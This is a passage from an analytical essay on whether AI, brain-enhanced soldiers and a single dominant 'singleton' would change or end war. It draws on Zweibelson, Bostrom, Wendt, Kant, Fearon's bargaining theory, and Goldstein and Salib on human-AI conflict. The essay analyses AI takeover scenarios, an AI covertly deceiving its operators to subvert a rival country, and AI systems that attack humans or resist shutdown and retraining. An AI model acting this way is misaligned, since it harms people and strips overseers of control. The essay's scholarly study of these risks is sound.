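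Zweibelson uses a grid to show how people might respond to these changes, for example if a country gave an AI the job of defending its capital against missiles. One axis separates *witting* people, who understand what they and the machine are doing together, from *unwitting* people, who cannot follow it. The other separates people *willing* to go along with the arrangement from those *unwilling* to.

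At first the officers in charge are witting and willing. They know how the system chooses its targets, and they ask for more of it because it stops most attacks. Then an enemy tricks it into shooting down an airliner. The officers still understand the system but now want to switch it off, which makes them witting and unwilling. Suppose the government keeps it anyway, and over the years the system learns to jam enemy radars, plant false signals and strike launch sites before anyone fires. Attacks become rare and the officers are content, but none of them can still explain the system's actions, so they are now unwitting and willing. Finally some begin to suspect that the system is provoking the attacks it prevents. They want to resist it but can't tell which of its actions to resist. Zweibelson calls this unwitting and unwilling position a paradox, because people in it reject something they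 cannot understand.

The grid shows that people can consent to a system without controlling it. The officers who trust the system without understanding it have less power over it than those who understood it and wanted it gone. But the grid only describes people's relationship to a machine, and showing that the nature of war would change takes a further argument. Many conscripts have fought without understanding their government's strategy, and that did not change the nature of war. A war in which nobody on either side understood the strategy would be new.

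Zweibelson also put dates on the grid. Witting people would occupy it from 2030 until between 2050 and 2070. The slide into not understanding would happen between 2040 and 2080, and superior minds would take over between 2075 and 2100. He took these dates from surveys in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which experts gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving between 2040 and 2050 and a 90% chance between 2065 and 2093. He called general AI "decades away, if ever possible", but later wrote as though only the timing were in doubt.

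AI has since advanced much faster than those surveys implied. This barely weakens the central argument, which is conditional: if machines come to decide far better and faster than people, competition will push people out of the decisions. The faster progress makes the question more urgent and undermines Zweibelson's assurance that human operators would dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two.

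Whether enhanced humans or superintelligent AI arrive first matters more than when they arrive. Zweibelson's timetable puts both in the same period, as alternative ways for a superior mind to take over the whole decision loop. So far software has improved much faster than brain implants, which remain limited to small trials. If that continues, people are more likely to end up under the control of a machine than of an enhanced human, and hybrids may be only a passing stage. Whether hybrids last also depends on whether a person adds anything to a machine that is already faster and more capable.

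### Conflict that nobody notices

Zweibelson (2024), in *War Becoming Phantasmal*, extends the unwitting half of the grid to "phantasmal" war, which its participants would be unable to perceive or perhaps even conceive of. People have disagreed about what war is, he writes, but until now everyone caught up in one could tell that it was happening. Although the Zulu and the British had very different ideas about war, both knew they were fighting at Isandlwana in 1879.

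In one of Zweibelson's examples, armed spacecraft from rival countries pass behind the Moon, where nobody can contact them, and only a trail of debris comes out the other side. The machines have destroyed one another without an order from anyone on Earth, and no one knows which fired first. In another, an AI uses millions of small deceptions to change an election, slow an economy and stir up domestic terrorism in a rival country, without telling its operators. Zweibelson also imagines two superintelligent machines fighting in cyberspace and finishing within nanoseconds. He compares people in such a world to a bomb-sniffing dog, which does useful work in a war without knowing that the war exists.

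Zweibelson's theory of war makes these examples difficult to classify. He holds that war is a social construction, which exists only as long as people collectively maintain the idea. He quotes the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a cocktail party in Paris so out of control that it killed people at a higher rate than the Battle of Austerlitz. Searle said it would still be a party, because what people take a social event to be partly determines what it is. If so, a conflict that nobody takes to be a war isn't one, however much damage it does. Zweibelson needs either a community of machines that recognises the war or a definition of war that doesn't depend on recognition.

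Clausewitz's definition of war requires an opponent who resists, but nobody has to call the fight a war. By that standard, the clash behind the Moon could be part of a war. If two submarines sank each other with no survivors, the fight would still be part of their countries' quarrel, even though no living person had seen it. The opposing wills are those of the governments that sent the vessels. If the governments had no quarrel and the spacecraft misread each other, the clash would be an accident, though Zweibelson is right that the wreckage could start a real war.

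The secret campaign against a rival country is harder to count as war. The victims might sense that something was wrong, but they would not know they had an enemy to resist. The country could be badly harmed, but it could not give in to a demand it had never heard. This is closer to sabotage or subversion than to a contest of wills. It would become a contest if the country worked out what was happening and fought back, or if its own AI was already fighting back. In the second case, people might not notice the fight, but the AI would still be resisting in pursuit of an aim they had given it.

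### Can unequal minds be at war?

Compagnoni considers a similar gap in understanding, but in his view war takes place between organised groups with a shared understanding of reality. People do not wage war on apes or cats, and he thinks an artificial general intelligence far beyond us would not wage war on us either. We would probably need a new word for whatever it did. By his definition, what Zweibelson calls a strange new kind of war would often not be war.

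The comparison with cats doesn't show that a large difference in intelligence rules out war, which depends on whether the weaker side can understand a demand and resist it. Cats are less intelligent than people, but they also can't organise to refuse a demand or negotiate terms. People facing a superior machine might be able to do both if it told them what it wanted. If it killed them without making any demand they could accept or refuse, that would resemble a massacre, which Clausewitz did not count as war either.

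Most hybrids would easily meet Compagnoni's condition. A soldier with a brain implant shares a language, a history and a fear of death with a soldier without one, and their governments can make demands that both populations understand. Only the most extreme enhancements, which Zweibelson places at the end of his timetable, would make it doubtful that hybrids meet the condition.

Compagnoni also disagrees with Layton about passion. He imagines a machine that values itself so highly that it treats almost any human activity as hostile and lives in permanent "AI-fear". Chance and policy might then lose their importance while passion, surprisingly, survived. This is speculation, since nobody has built such a machine, but it shows that a machine without human emotions might still have something that plays the same role in war.

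His more practical warning, about policy, applies to wars that people still start. If a state expects a relentless attack by an AI that is highly capable but not conscious, it has to prepare an equally relentless defence. Leaders would then have less influence once the fighting began, as Hoffman also feared. Even without superintelligence, two ordinary automated defences could create the same danger by returning each other's fire immediately and escalating before either government had decided what it wanted.

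## The case that a single dominant power would end war or replace it

Two automated defences can escalate against each other only while there are two of them. If one power became strong enough to rule everyone, it would have no equal left to fight. This reasoning applies whether the dominant power is a machine, a world republic or a dictatorship, and it runs in four steps:

1. War needs at least two parties that can each contest the outcome by force.
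2. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside.
3. So nobody can contest a singleton's supremacy by force.
4. So once a singleton exists, there can be no more war over who rules.

The second step is true by definition, since a power that rivals could overthrow would not be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. The first step is less clear, because "contest" can mean either fighting back or having some chance of winning. Clausewitz's definition of war requires only that the defender resists. In 1943, Jewish fighters in the Warsaw ghetto held out for nearly a month against German forces they had no hope of defeating. If that was war, a hopeless revolt against a singleton would be war too. The argument therefore shows that nobody could take power from a singleton by force, but not that war would end.

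### What a singleton might leave in place

Smaller groups could still fight each other if the singleton allowed it. Suppose two provinces go to war over a river. Neither threatens the singleton, so it might choose not to intervene. This would be a war in the ordinary sense, even though the singleton could end it at any moment.

Revolts could also continue. A singleton can prevent threats to its supremacy, but a revolt with no chance of success doesn't threaten it, and people sometimes rebel out of despair or because they misjudge their chances. Perfect surveillance might catch the plotters before any fighting began. Bostrom expects better surveillance to make a singleton easier to create and maintain, but his definition doesn't require a singleton to watch everyone.

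A singleton could kill people on a vast scale, which would be a massacre rather than a war if the victims could not fight back. In the twentieth century the Soviet and Chinese governments caused the deaths of millions of their own people in peacetime. War could disappear while governments, or the one remaining government, killed more people than before.

### What the world would gain and lose

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. In an arms race, for example, each side might prefer that nobody built a new weapon, but each builds it for fear that the other will. Such races are expensive even when no war follows, and they could end in extinction if the weapons are powerful enough. A singleton could forbid the weapon and enforce the ban.

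The same reasoning applies to competition that has little to do with war. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson, rival groups racing to colonise space burn up resources they could have shared. Evolution could favour ways of life that hardly anyone would choose, and a singleton could change which ones spread. Bostrom also worries that one state or group might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to take enormous resources for itself. That group might then become a singleton, so his worry is in effect an argument for forming a fairer one first.

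All these benefits depend on the singleton being good. Bostrom points out that when one state goes bad, other states limit the damage. They may overtake it economically or invade it, its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and the example of better-run countries may inspire reform. Millions of East Germans left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and many who stayed could watch West German television. If a singleton went bad, the whole of civilisation would go bad with it, and nobody could leave and no outside power could correct it.

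War is one way to correct a bad government. Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, after they had killed a large part of the population. If nobody could fight such a war, the world would be safer from aggression but would lose a last resort against tyranny. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies within it, but a bad singleton would have little reason to do the same.

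Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force would be dangerous while its opponents still had significant power, but he adds that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* traces a similar worry to Rousseau, who argued in 1756 that the harm done in creating a world government might outweigh any benefit from having it.

### Five outcomes and a claim that nobody can predict them

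Zweibelson's *The Singleton Paradox* is mainly about a superintelligent AI, and most of the outcomes he describes depend on the AI's goals. In the best of them, the AI settles disputes so well and so persuasively that nobody has a reason to fight, and the idea of war dies out. The provinces quarrelling over the river would stop because both were content with the settlement, not because the AI dominated them, and they would have no wish to fight even if they still could. Zweibelson also considers an AI that looks after only the people its makers specified, which would be much less reassuring for everyone else.

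Extinction would end war too. The AI might see humans as competitors for resources, or decide that the species ought not to exist. People might also destroy themselves by using nuclear or biological weapons to stop it from taking over. Immanuel Kant warned in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795, translated by Ian Johnston in 2012) that a war of extermination would bring perpetual peace only over "the vast graveyard of the human race".

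Zweibelson also describes a total war between two AIs built by different countries, in which people on both sides no longer make the decisions. The AIs would be fighting over which of them became a singleton. Neither would be one yet, because neither could prevent threats to its supremacy.

In another outcome, an overseer tolerates wars among humans but limits them in ways they don't understand. Governments wrongly believe they control their most powerful weapons. For the people fighting, this could still be an ordinary war. The 1973 conflict between Israel and its Arab opponents was a war even though the United States and the Soviet Union pressed both sides into a ceasefire. The overseer's limits would be firmer and better hidden, but the two sides would still have a quarrel and resist each other.

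Finally, people might live in something like a zoo without knowing it. Zweibelson compares them to ants in a museum, which cannot tell their colony from one in the wild. The AI would protect them, and they would have no more wars. By design, no human could find evidence for or against this outcome, so it is hard to say much about it.

Zweibelson thinks ordinary minds would be unable to predict what a superintelligent singleton would do. He compares its arrival to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which nobody can see. Yet he also writes that the first superintelligent AI would probably stop others from catching up, and that a singleton would probably use up the Earth's resources and expand into space. If its behaviour were completely unpredictable, he would have no grounds for either forecast, and nobody would have grounds to think either peace or extinction more likely.

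A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. A chess beginner can't predict a grandmaster's moves but can safely predict that the grandmaster will win. In the same way, people may be unable to guess a superintelligent AI's goals and still expect it to stop its rivals, because almost any goal is easier to achieve without rivals. The four-step argument also holds, since it depends only on the singleton's power. Which of Zweibelson's outcomes would occur depends largely on how the singleton would use that power, which remains uncertain.

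The unpredictability comes from superintelligence, and a singleton need not be superintelligent. The citizens of a world republic, for example, could read its laws and watch its parliament debate them. Zweibelson himself urges armed forces to study these futures now, which would be pointless if nobody could learn anything about them.

### World government without superintelligence

Philosophers argued about a single world power long before anyone imagined an artificial one, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) describes how the subject returned to mainstream scholarship. The older arguments assume human rulers, so they help separate the effects of domination from the effects of superior intelligence.

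In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people without a government live in a war of all against all. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, so everyone is better off obeying a common power that keeps the peace. Hobbes did not think states had to obey one too. As the political scientist Alexander Wendt explains in *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), states are harder to destroy than individuals, so they can put up with having no ruler above them.

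Daniel Deudney, another political scientist, answers that nuclear missiles have removed this difference by making states easier to destroy. Wendt accepts that states have become more fragile but doubts that this is enough to make them unite. Nuclear-armed states can deter one another by threatening to retaliate, and during the Cold War they preferred that stand-off to giving up their sovereignty.

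Wendt also points out that Hobbes can explain why people should obey a ruler who already has a monopoly of force, but not how the ruler gets it. A ruler needs soldiers and police, but they have weapons and could attack one another, and no higher power exists to protect them. Human rulers never fully escape this problem, which is why dictators fall when their guards refuse to shoot. If a machine that operated its weapons directly became a singleton, it would have no guards to persuade, so it could be more secure than any ruler Hobbes had in mind.

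Kant expected world domination to fail. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He accepted that a world republic was right in theory, but he thought states would refuse to join one, so he proposed a growing alliance against war instead. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) links his fear of despotism to a "state of states" established by coercion. On that reading, he objected more to forcing states together than to world government itself.

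Kant was writing when an order could take months to reach a distant colony, and modern communications have weakened his point about territory. But he also expected the despotism to fall, whereas Bostrom thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let a singleton last forever.

Wendt is more hopeful. He argues that a world state with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence is inevitable, and guesses that it will arrive within 100 to 200 years. He sees two pressures leading to it. Competition between states makes weapons more destructive and war less bearable. Besides safety, people also want others to recognise them as equals with rights.

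Wendt describes five stages that end in a world state. States begin as enemies with no obligations to each other. They then recognise one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars, and later agree to settle disputes without violence. In the fourth stage, they promise to defend any member that is attacked. Even this arrangement is unstable, because a state could withdraw and rearm, and only a world state can make the promises enforceable. A world state needn't have a single army or leader. Wendt thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole world, would qualify.

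On this theory, conquest alone cannot produce a lasting world state. If the Axis powers had conquered the world in the Second World War, the peoples they ruled would eventually have broken away, unless the conquerors had recognised them as equals, which would have turned the empire into a legitimate world state. Wendt similarly replies to Kant that a despotic world state is possible but would not last, and that a world of sovereign states is already despotic in one respect, since a powerful state can kill foreigners without answering to them.

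Wendt's historical evidence is suggestive at best. He cites Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. But the number could keep falling without reaching one, and it rose in the twentieth century as colonies became independent. Wendt counts that rise as progress too, because he thinks peoples need to be recognized in their own right before they will join a larger political community. If both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to see what pattern would count against it. *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (Shannon, 2005) replied that a world state is possible but human choices could still prevent it.

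Even if Wendt is right about human empires, his argument may not apply to machines. He thinks domination fails partly because holding people down takes so many resources, especially as destructive weapons spread to small states and armed groups. Constant surveillance and robotic police could make it take far fewer. He also follows Hegel in thinking that a master has a reason to free his slave, because a slave's recognition gives him no real satisfaction. A machine might not want anyone's recognition, and so might not have that reason.

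In *Bounding Power*, Deudney proposes a way to end war between states without putting anyone in charge of them. He calls it "negarchy", which a Carnegie Council review of the book explains as a system where the parties keep order mainly by restraining one another. It is an alternative to both anarchy, where no authority keeps order, and hierarchy, where order comes from subordination. Deudney thinks security now requires a world government of this kind, because technology has enlarged the area within which people can destroy each other. Such a government has to guard against despotism at home as well as attack from abroad.

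His historical example, in *The Philadelphian system* (1995), is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. The states kept much of their independence, and the Constitution divided power so that no one could easily seize all of it. But the arrangement ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people, and millions lived in slavery under it for as long as it lasted. In a global version, nuclear powers that reject liberal government might see the inspections and arms controls as American domination.

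Deudney's union would be a singleton only in Bostrom's broad sense, and only if its members coordinated well enough to act as one agency. If they could block each other's decisions, it would not be a singleton, and war among them would remain possible. Keeping any one member from ruling the rest may require accepting some possibility of war.

### Peace or suppressed war

Wendt says that any violence left under a world state would be crime, but Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that rebellion "is but war renewed". A government that considers itself legitimate regards rebels as criminals, even if they have never accepted its authority and regard the fighting as war. When the American Union broke up in 1861, the federal government called the Confederates rebels but in practice held many of those it captured as prisoners of war.

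If nobody fights back, whether a single dominant power has ended war depends on what peace means. A world too frightened to resist would not be at war in Clausewitz's sense. Kant had a stricter standard for peace. He called a treaty a mere truce if either side secretly meant to fight again when it got the chance, and he counted a constant threat of hostilities as a state of war. By that standard, domination produces only a truce if its subjects are waiting for the dominant power to weaken.

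One test is therefore whether peace would last if the singleton stopped enforcing its rule for a year. Every government relies on force to some extent, but in a stable democracy most people would not start a civil war if the police went on strike. By contrast, Gray thought it normal for communities to fight when an empire broke up, which suggests that many imperial peaces had suppressed quarrels without settling them. A world republic that most people accepted would probably pass this test, but a conqueror's empire probably would not.

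A singleton that never relaxed its control would never face the test. Asking people whether they accepted its rule would be a poor substitute, because people under constant surveillance have good reason to say yes. Mind control would make even honest answers unreliable. If a singleton altered its subjects until none of them wished to resist, they would have no hidden plans to fight, so their peace would not count as a mere truce under Kant's test. But they would not have agreed to the peace either, and Kant's objection to despotism, that it destroys freedom, would still apply.

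## The case that war is failed bargaining, whoever the parties are

People who obey a ruler only until it weakens have not settled their quarrel with it. The bargaining theory of war is an attempt to explain why parties to a quarrel so often fail to settle, even though both lose something by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gave the theory its standard form. His model assumes only two parties that want different things and choose what serves them best. It doesn't depend on anger, fear or courage, so in principle it applies to two machines, or to a machine and a human government, as well as to two kings.

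The model explains why wars start but doesn't define war, so a reader can accept both it and Clausewitz's account. It is still relevant to hybrids and dominant powers. If the same few obstacles to a bargain cause war between any rational parties, new kinds of fighter matter mainly because they make those obstacles larger or smaller.

### Why a deal always exists

Suppose A and B both want a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A a and B b, both measured as shares of the territory's value. A can expect p − a from a war, and B can expect 1 − p − b. A prefers any peaceful share above p − a. B prefers peace if A's share is below p + b, because B then keeps more than 1 − p − b. Any split that gives A between p − a and p + b is therefore better for both than war. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range. Its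 width is a + b, so it exists whenever war costs anything.

If p = 0.6 and a = b = 0.1, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. The total is only 0.8 because the fighting destroys the other 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both sides than war. If A takes 0.6 and B takes 0.4, each gets 0.1 more than it would expect from war.

This undermines a common explanation of war, that each side expected to gain more than it lost. If A now holds only 0.3 of the territory, it can expect to gain by fighting. That explains why A makes a demand, but not why the two sides fight, since B could concede enough to satisfy A and both would avoid the losses of war. Fearon makes the same objection to the idea that wars happen because no world government prevents them. Without a world government, states are able to fight, but that doesn't explain why they choose something so wasteful.

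The range of acceptable deals shrinks as the costs of war fall. If robots cut each side's cost to 0.02, A's share has to be between 0.58 and 0.62. A deal is still possible, but a small misjudgment can prevent it. This partly supports Hoffman's worry that governments with robots would go to war more easily.

### Secrets and bluffs

Negotiations can fail because each side knows things about itself that the other does not. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6, but B has a secret weapon and puts its own chance at 0.7. A wants at least 0.5 of the territory and B wants at least 0.6, so no division can satisfy both. They could resolve this by comparing what they know. Fearon argues that they don't because each side can get better terms by exaggerating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

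Sometimes a side also has to hide its strength to keep it. On the eve of Japan's war with Russia in 1904, the Japanese chief of staff gave his country an even chance of winning if it attacked at once, while Russian leaders felt almost certain of victory. Japan had excellent intelligence and a newly reformed army. But the Russians would not have believed a boast about these advantages, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

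Even if two sides agree about who would win, they can misjudge how much the other is willing to suffer. Suppose p, A's chance of winning, is 0.6 and war would cost A 0.1, but A doesn't know what it would cost B. A thinks there is a 60% chance that the cost to B is 0.3, in which case B would accept a demand for 0.9 of the territory, and a 40% chance that it is only 0.1, in which case B would fight over anything above 0.7. A is sure to get 0.7 if it demands that much, but if it demands 0.9 it can expect 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, where 0.5 is A's expected payoff from war. If A is rational, it therefore makes the larger demand and runs a 40% risk of war. B can't dissuade A by saying that war would cost B little, because B would say so even if it weren't true.

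German leaders discounted Russian warnings for this reason in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Berlin had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops, which a bluffer would hesitate to do, but mobilising can also bring war closer.

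*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, the model explains why A takes a 40% risk, but only luck determines whether B is the kind that fights. The theory is therefore better at identifying dangerous situations than at predicting wars.

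### Stakes that nobody can divide

Fearon accepts that an indivisible stake could make war rational but doubts that this happens often. The Spanish throne seemed indivisible because only one prince could take it, and a dispute over which one set off the Franco-Prussian War of 1870. Even when a stake seems indivisible, states can pay each other, trade one issue for another or take turns. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Governments could also draw lots for a throne, but that would help only if the loser accepted the result.

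### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep one. This is a commitment problem, and it can cause war even when neither side has any secrets.

States face a similar problem when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, but only 0.45 if B did, and each side still loses 0.1 by fighting. A can get 0.65 by attacking, so it won't settle for less. B can get 0.45 by attacking, so it won't let A have more than 0.55, and no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more often makes other disputes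 harder to settle. Weapons that act within seconds could make the advantage of striking first larger than it was in 1914.

Commitment problems also arise when one side is growing stronger. Suppose the territory is worth 1 now and a total of 4 in the future. A would win a war now with probability 0.6 and a later war with certainty. Each side loses a tenth of what is at stake by fighting, and whoever wins a war now keeps the territory for good.

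If B fights now, it has a 0.4 chance of winning everything and loses a tenth of the total in the fighting, so it can expect 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole territory now, worth 1. Later, A could take everything by force while losing a tenth, so it will not accept less than nine tenths. That leaves B at most 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to B, less than the 1.5 it expects from war, so B fights.

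The war leaves both worse off than a deal they both know is possible. A can expect only 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from fighting now, while a permanent 60–40 split would give A 3 and B 2. A would gladly promise that split to avoid being attacked. But B knows that A will ask for more once it is stronger, and that nobody can stop A from doing so.

Now suppose that A's chance of winning stays at 0.6. Peace holds because neither side's position is about to change. The 60–40 split gives B 0.4 now and 1.6 later, for a total of 2, compared with the 1.5 it could expect from war. A has no reason to break the deal by force later, because fighting would bring it 0.5 × 4 = 2, less than the 2.4 it gets from the deal. Even if A later demanded 0.7, the most B would accept without fighting, B would still get 1.2 later, and A could easily give it the 0.3 now that would bring its total to 1.5.

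When A is rising, the margin is narrow, 1.4 against 1.5, because the example assumes that A later leaves B the most it would concede. In Fearon's version the stronger side takes as much as it can, so B would fight even if A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.8.

B fears the peace it would later have to accept, not a later attack by A. German leaders in 1914 had this fear about Russia's growing army, which would have let Russia push harder in the Balkans without invading anyone. A rival about to become a singleton is the extreme case, since its chance of winning will soon be close to 1. People who propose ways to avoid war over advanced AI therefore look for promises that the winner could not break. A singleton could enforce bargains among its subjects, which would remove many of their reasons to fight, but nobody could hold it to its own promises.

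### Humans and AI as bargaining parties

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have their own goals, can reason strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would not need to bargain with humans. AI systems could fight without having a state, either as guerrillas or as one side in a civil war inside a country that had enslaved them.

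Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree about who would win a war between them. No such war has ever been fought, and nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. The two sides are also vulnerable to different weapons, since germs that kill people do not affect software. AI systems can behave unexpectedly in new situations, and even their makers have trouble explaining how they reach decisions.

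This shows that the outcome would be hard to predict, but not that the two sides would disagree about the odds. Two sides that are equally unsure could both put them at 50–50 and settle. Goldstein replies that humans and AI may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people may refuse to believe that a machine could be more than a docile slave. His point about human overconfidence is more convincing. AI systems learn from human writing, so they may estimate odds much as people do, but people who are sure of winning will see no reason to offer a machine anything.

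Goldstein also expects commitment problems, because AI keeps getting stronger. Systems improve as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and they increasingly help to build their successors. He thinks sudden jumps are especially dangerous, because rational parties may be able to keep adjusting a deal if power shifts gradually.

The obvious compromises would shift power. An AI that humans allowed to improve itself a little would be stronger in the next negotiation, while one that accepted an off switch would become the weaker party. Finland had a similar problem in 1939, when Stalin demanded some tiny islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused, less because of the islands than because of what he might demand once he had them. In Fearon's view, both sides had wanted to avoid the war that followed.

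War over AI's growth might be easier to avoid than war over a state's rise. Germany could not have stopped Russia's growth without a war, but people build the data centres that AI depends on and could build fewer. This would work only if competing companies and governments held back together, and an AI that was trying to grow might treat the limit as an attack.

Goldstein's last concern is how far a war would go once it started. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can limit a war by stopping at lines that both recognise without discussing them, such as a coastline or the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. These lines work best when each side has something similar to lose. AI systems may have no civilians or cities that we could spare in return for them sparing ours, and their data centres may stand in the middle of human cities. Goldstein suggests making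 the two sides more alike, perhaps by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. A border might help contain a war, but the territory would also be a source of power, which raises the problem of the Finnish islands again.

### Trade instead of trust

Goldstein also recommends trade, and he and the law professor Peter Salib turned this into a legal proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They start from a game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack the other or ignore it. A human attack can mean shutting the AI down or retraining it, which the law now allows its owner to do.

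If both sides ignore each other, each gets 3,000. If one attacks while the other does nothing, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had at peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Any figures in the same order lead to the same result.

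Several simple remedies fail. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects to be shut down. A legal right not to be shut down isn't credible, because humans could withdraw it as the AI grew more capable. A contract not to attack also fails, because if one side destroyed the other, there would be no working court to enforce it.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a deal of that size, and each deal leaves both parties better off. If the two sides expect enough of these deals, each would lose more by destroying the other than it could gain by seizing what the other has.

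How well trade prevents war depends on what each side expects the other to do. Suppose the prospect of trade raises the value of peace from 3,000 to 6,000 for each side and leaves the other figures unchanged. Attacking a peaceful partner now brings in less than trading with it. But a side that expects to be attacked should still attack, since it would get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. Trade makes peace worthwhile for two sides that already trust each other, but it doesn't remove the fear of a first strike.

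The AXRP interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) considers, among other objections, whether rights for AI might themselves lead to war. The example of the rising rival shows how they could. An AI that keeps what it earns can buy more computing power and become a more dangerous opponent. Salib and Goldstein count gradual accumulation as an advantage because it replaces a single violent grab for resources. But if people expect the accumulation to end with the AI in control, they have a reason to fight while they can still win.

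Trade also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein answer with the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others. Suppose a machine can produce 1,000 units of value an hour by doing research or 50 by cleaning, while a person can produce 10 by cleaning. The machine gains by paying people to clean while it does research.

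This shows that trading with people can be better than having nothing to do with them, but not that it is better than conquest. The machine gains at most 10 from each hour of human work, and it might gain more by taking the land and electricity that those people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. Their proposal is for the long period they expect before AI becomes that powerful.

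One practical difficulty is that a company has less reason to build an AI that is allowed to keep its own earnings. Another is that a court would have to decide whether a million copies of one system are one owner or a million, which Salib and Goldstein leave open.

### Could machines make better bargains?

Machines might overcome some of the obstacles that keep human negotiators from reaching a deal. No government can inspect a foreign leader's thoughts, but two states could let inspectors examine the software that directs their forces. They could also give their secret war plans to a neutral program that reported only each side's chance of winning and then deleted the plans. With such a program, Japan could have shown Russia in 1904 that it was stronger than it looked without revealing how it meant to attack. Both sides would have to enter honest data, however, and a state could show inspectors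 one program while running another. Inspecting the real program might not help much either if, as Goldstein says, people can't reliably tell what an AI system will do.

A machine might also be able to bind itself. In the example of the rising rival, A could put its forces under software that would not fight for more than 60% of the territory, even once victory was certain. If B could verify this, it would expect 2 from peace and would not attack. But this would work only if A could not rewrite the software, replace it or build a second army without it. A state about to become unbeatable could probably do at least one of these.

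Binding commitments can also cause wars. With p at 0.6, suppose A's machine commits itself to fight unless A gets 0.68 of the territory. B would give in, because 0.32 is better than the 0.3 it could expect from war. But B's machine may already have committed itself to fight unless B gets 0.48, which A would have accepted if it were still free to choose. Each demand is within the bargaining range, but they add up to more than the whole territory, so the machines fight. Human negotiators can back down at the last moment, which is a weakness in bargaining but would have prevented this war.

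### What the model leaves out

Fearon sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who gain from war while other people suffer for it, though he thinks both matter in practice. His reading of the historical record suggests that error may matter more than secrecy about military strength. When an enemy refuses to back down in a crisis, a rational leader should suspect that the enemy is stronger than expected and lower his estimate of his chance of winning. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a leader had done so. Machines might make fewer mistakes of this kind, but experiments on how language models behave in crises are a better guide to that than Fearon's model.

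Honour and hatred are harder to fit into the bargaining model. The fighters in the Warsaw ghetto, for example, were not holding out for better terms. A theorist could add a value for dying with dignity or making an enemy suffer, and the bargaining range would disappear once that value outweighed the losses from war. But a theorist who adds such a value whenever a war is hard to explain can account for any war afterwards without being able to predict it. Machines without pride or hatred might fit the model better than people.

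A machine could also violate one of the model's assumptions more easily than most human leaders would. Fearon assumes that neither side likes gambling, so each would take half the stake for certain over an even chance of all or nothing. He mentions Hitler as a possible exception. Suppose A is an AI that can achieve its goal only by controlling the whole territory, so any smaller share is worthless to it. It will prefer a 60% chance of everything to any compromise, and B can avoid war only by surrendering. The AI is rational and neither side has lied or broken a promise, but no compromise is acceptable to both. An AI that merely wanted as much territory as possible would still bargain, because 0.6 of the territory for certain is better than the 0.5 it could expect from a war.

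## Do people joined to machines fight better than machines alone?

The bargaining model treats a government that fights with hybrids the same as one that fights with robots. The argument that hybrids would wage a different kind of war depends on the difference between the two, and it matters most if hybrids last. If machines fight better alone, armies have a reason to take people out of their decisions, and hybrids will be temporary.

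The answer may be different for a soldier with an implant than for a commander who takes advice from software. Researchers have run many experiments on people taking advice from AI, but implants are still an experimental treatment for a small number of severely disabled patients.

### What implants can do in 2026

Casey Harrell, an American with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, speaks through a brain implant. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes a study in which the device turned his brain signals into speech with 99% accuracy over two years of daily use. He used it without researchers present for about 3,800 hours, more than five hours a day, and he works full time. This is much more than a laboratory demonstration, but the study covers only one patient, and talking at home is easier than controlling a weapon under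 fire.

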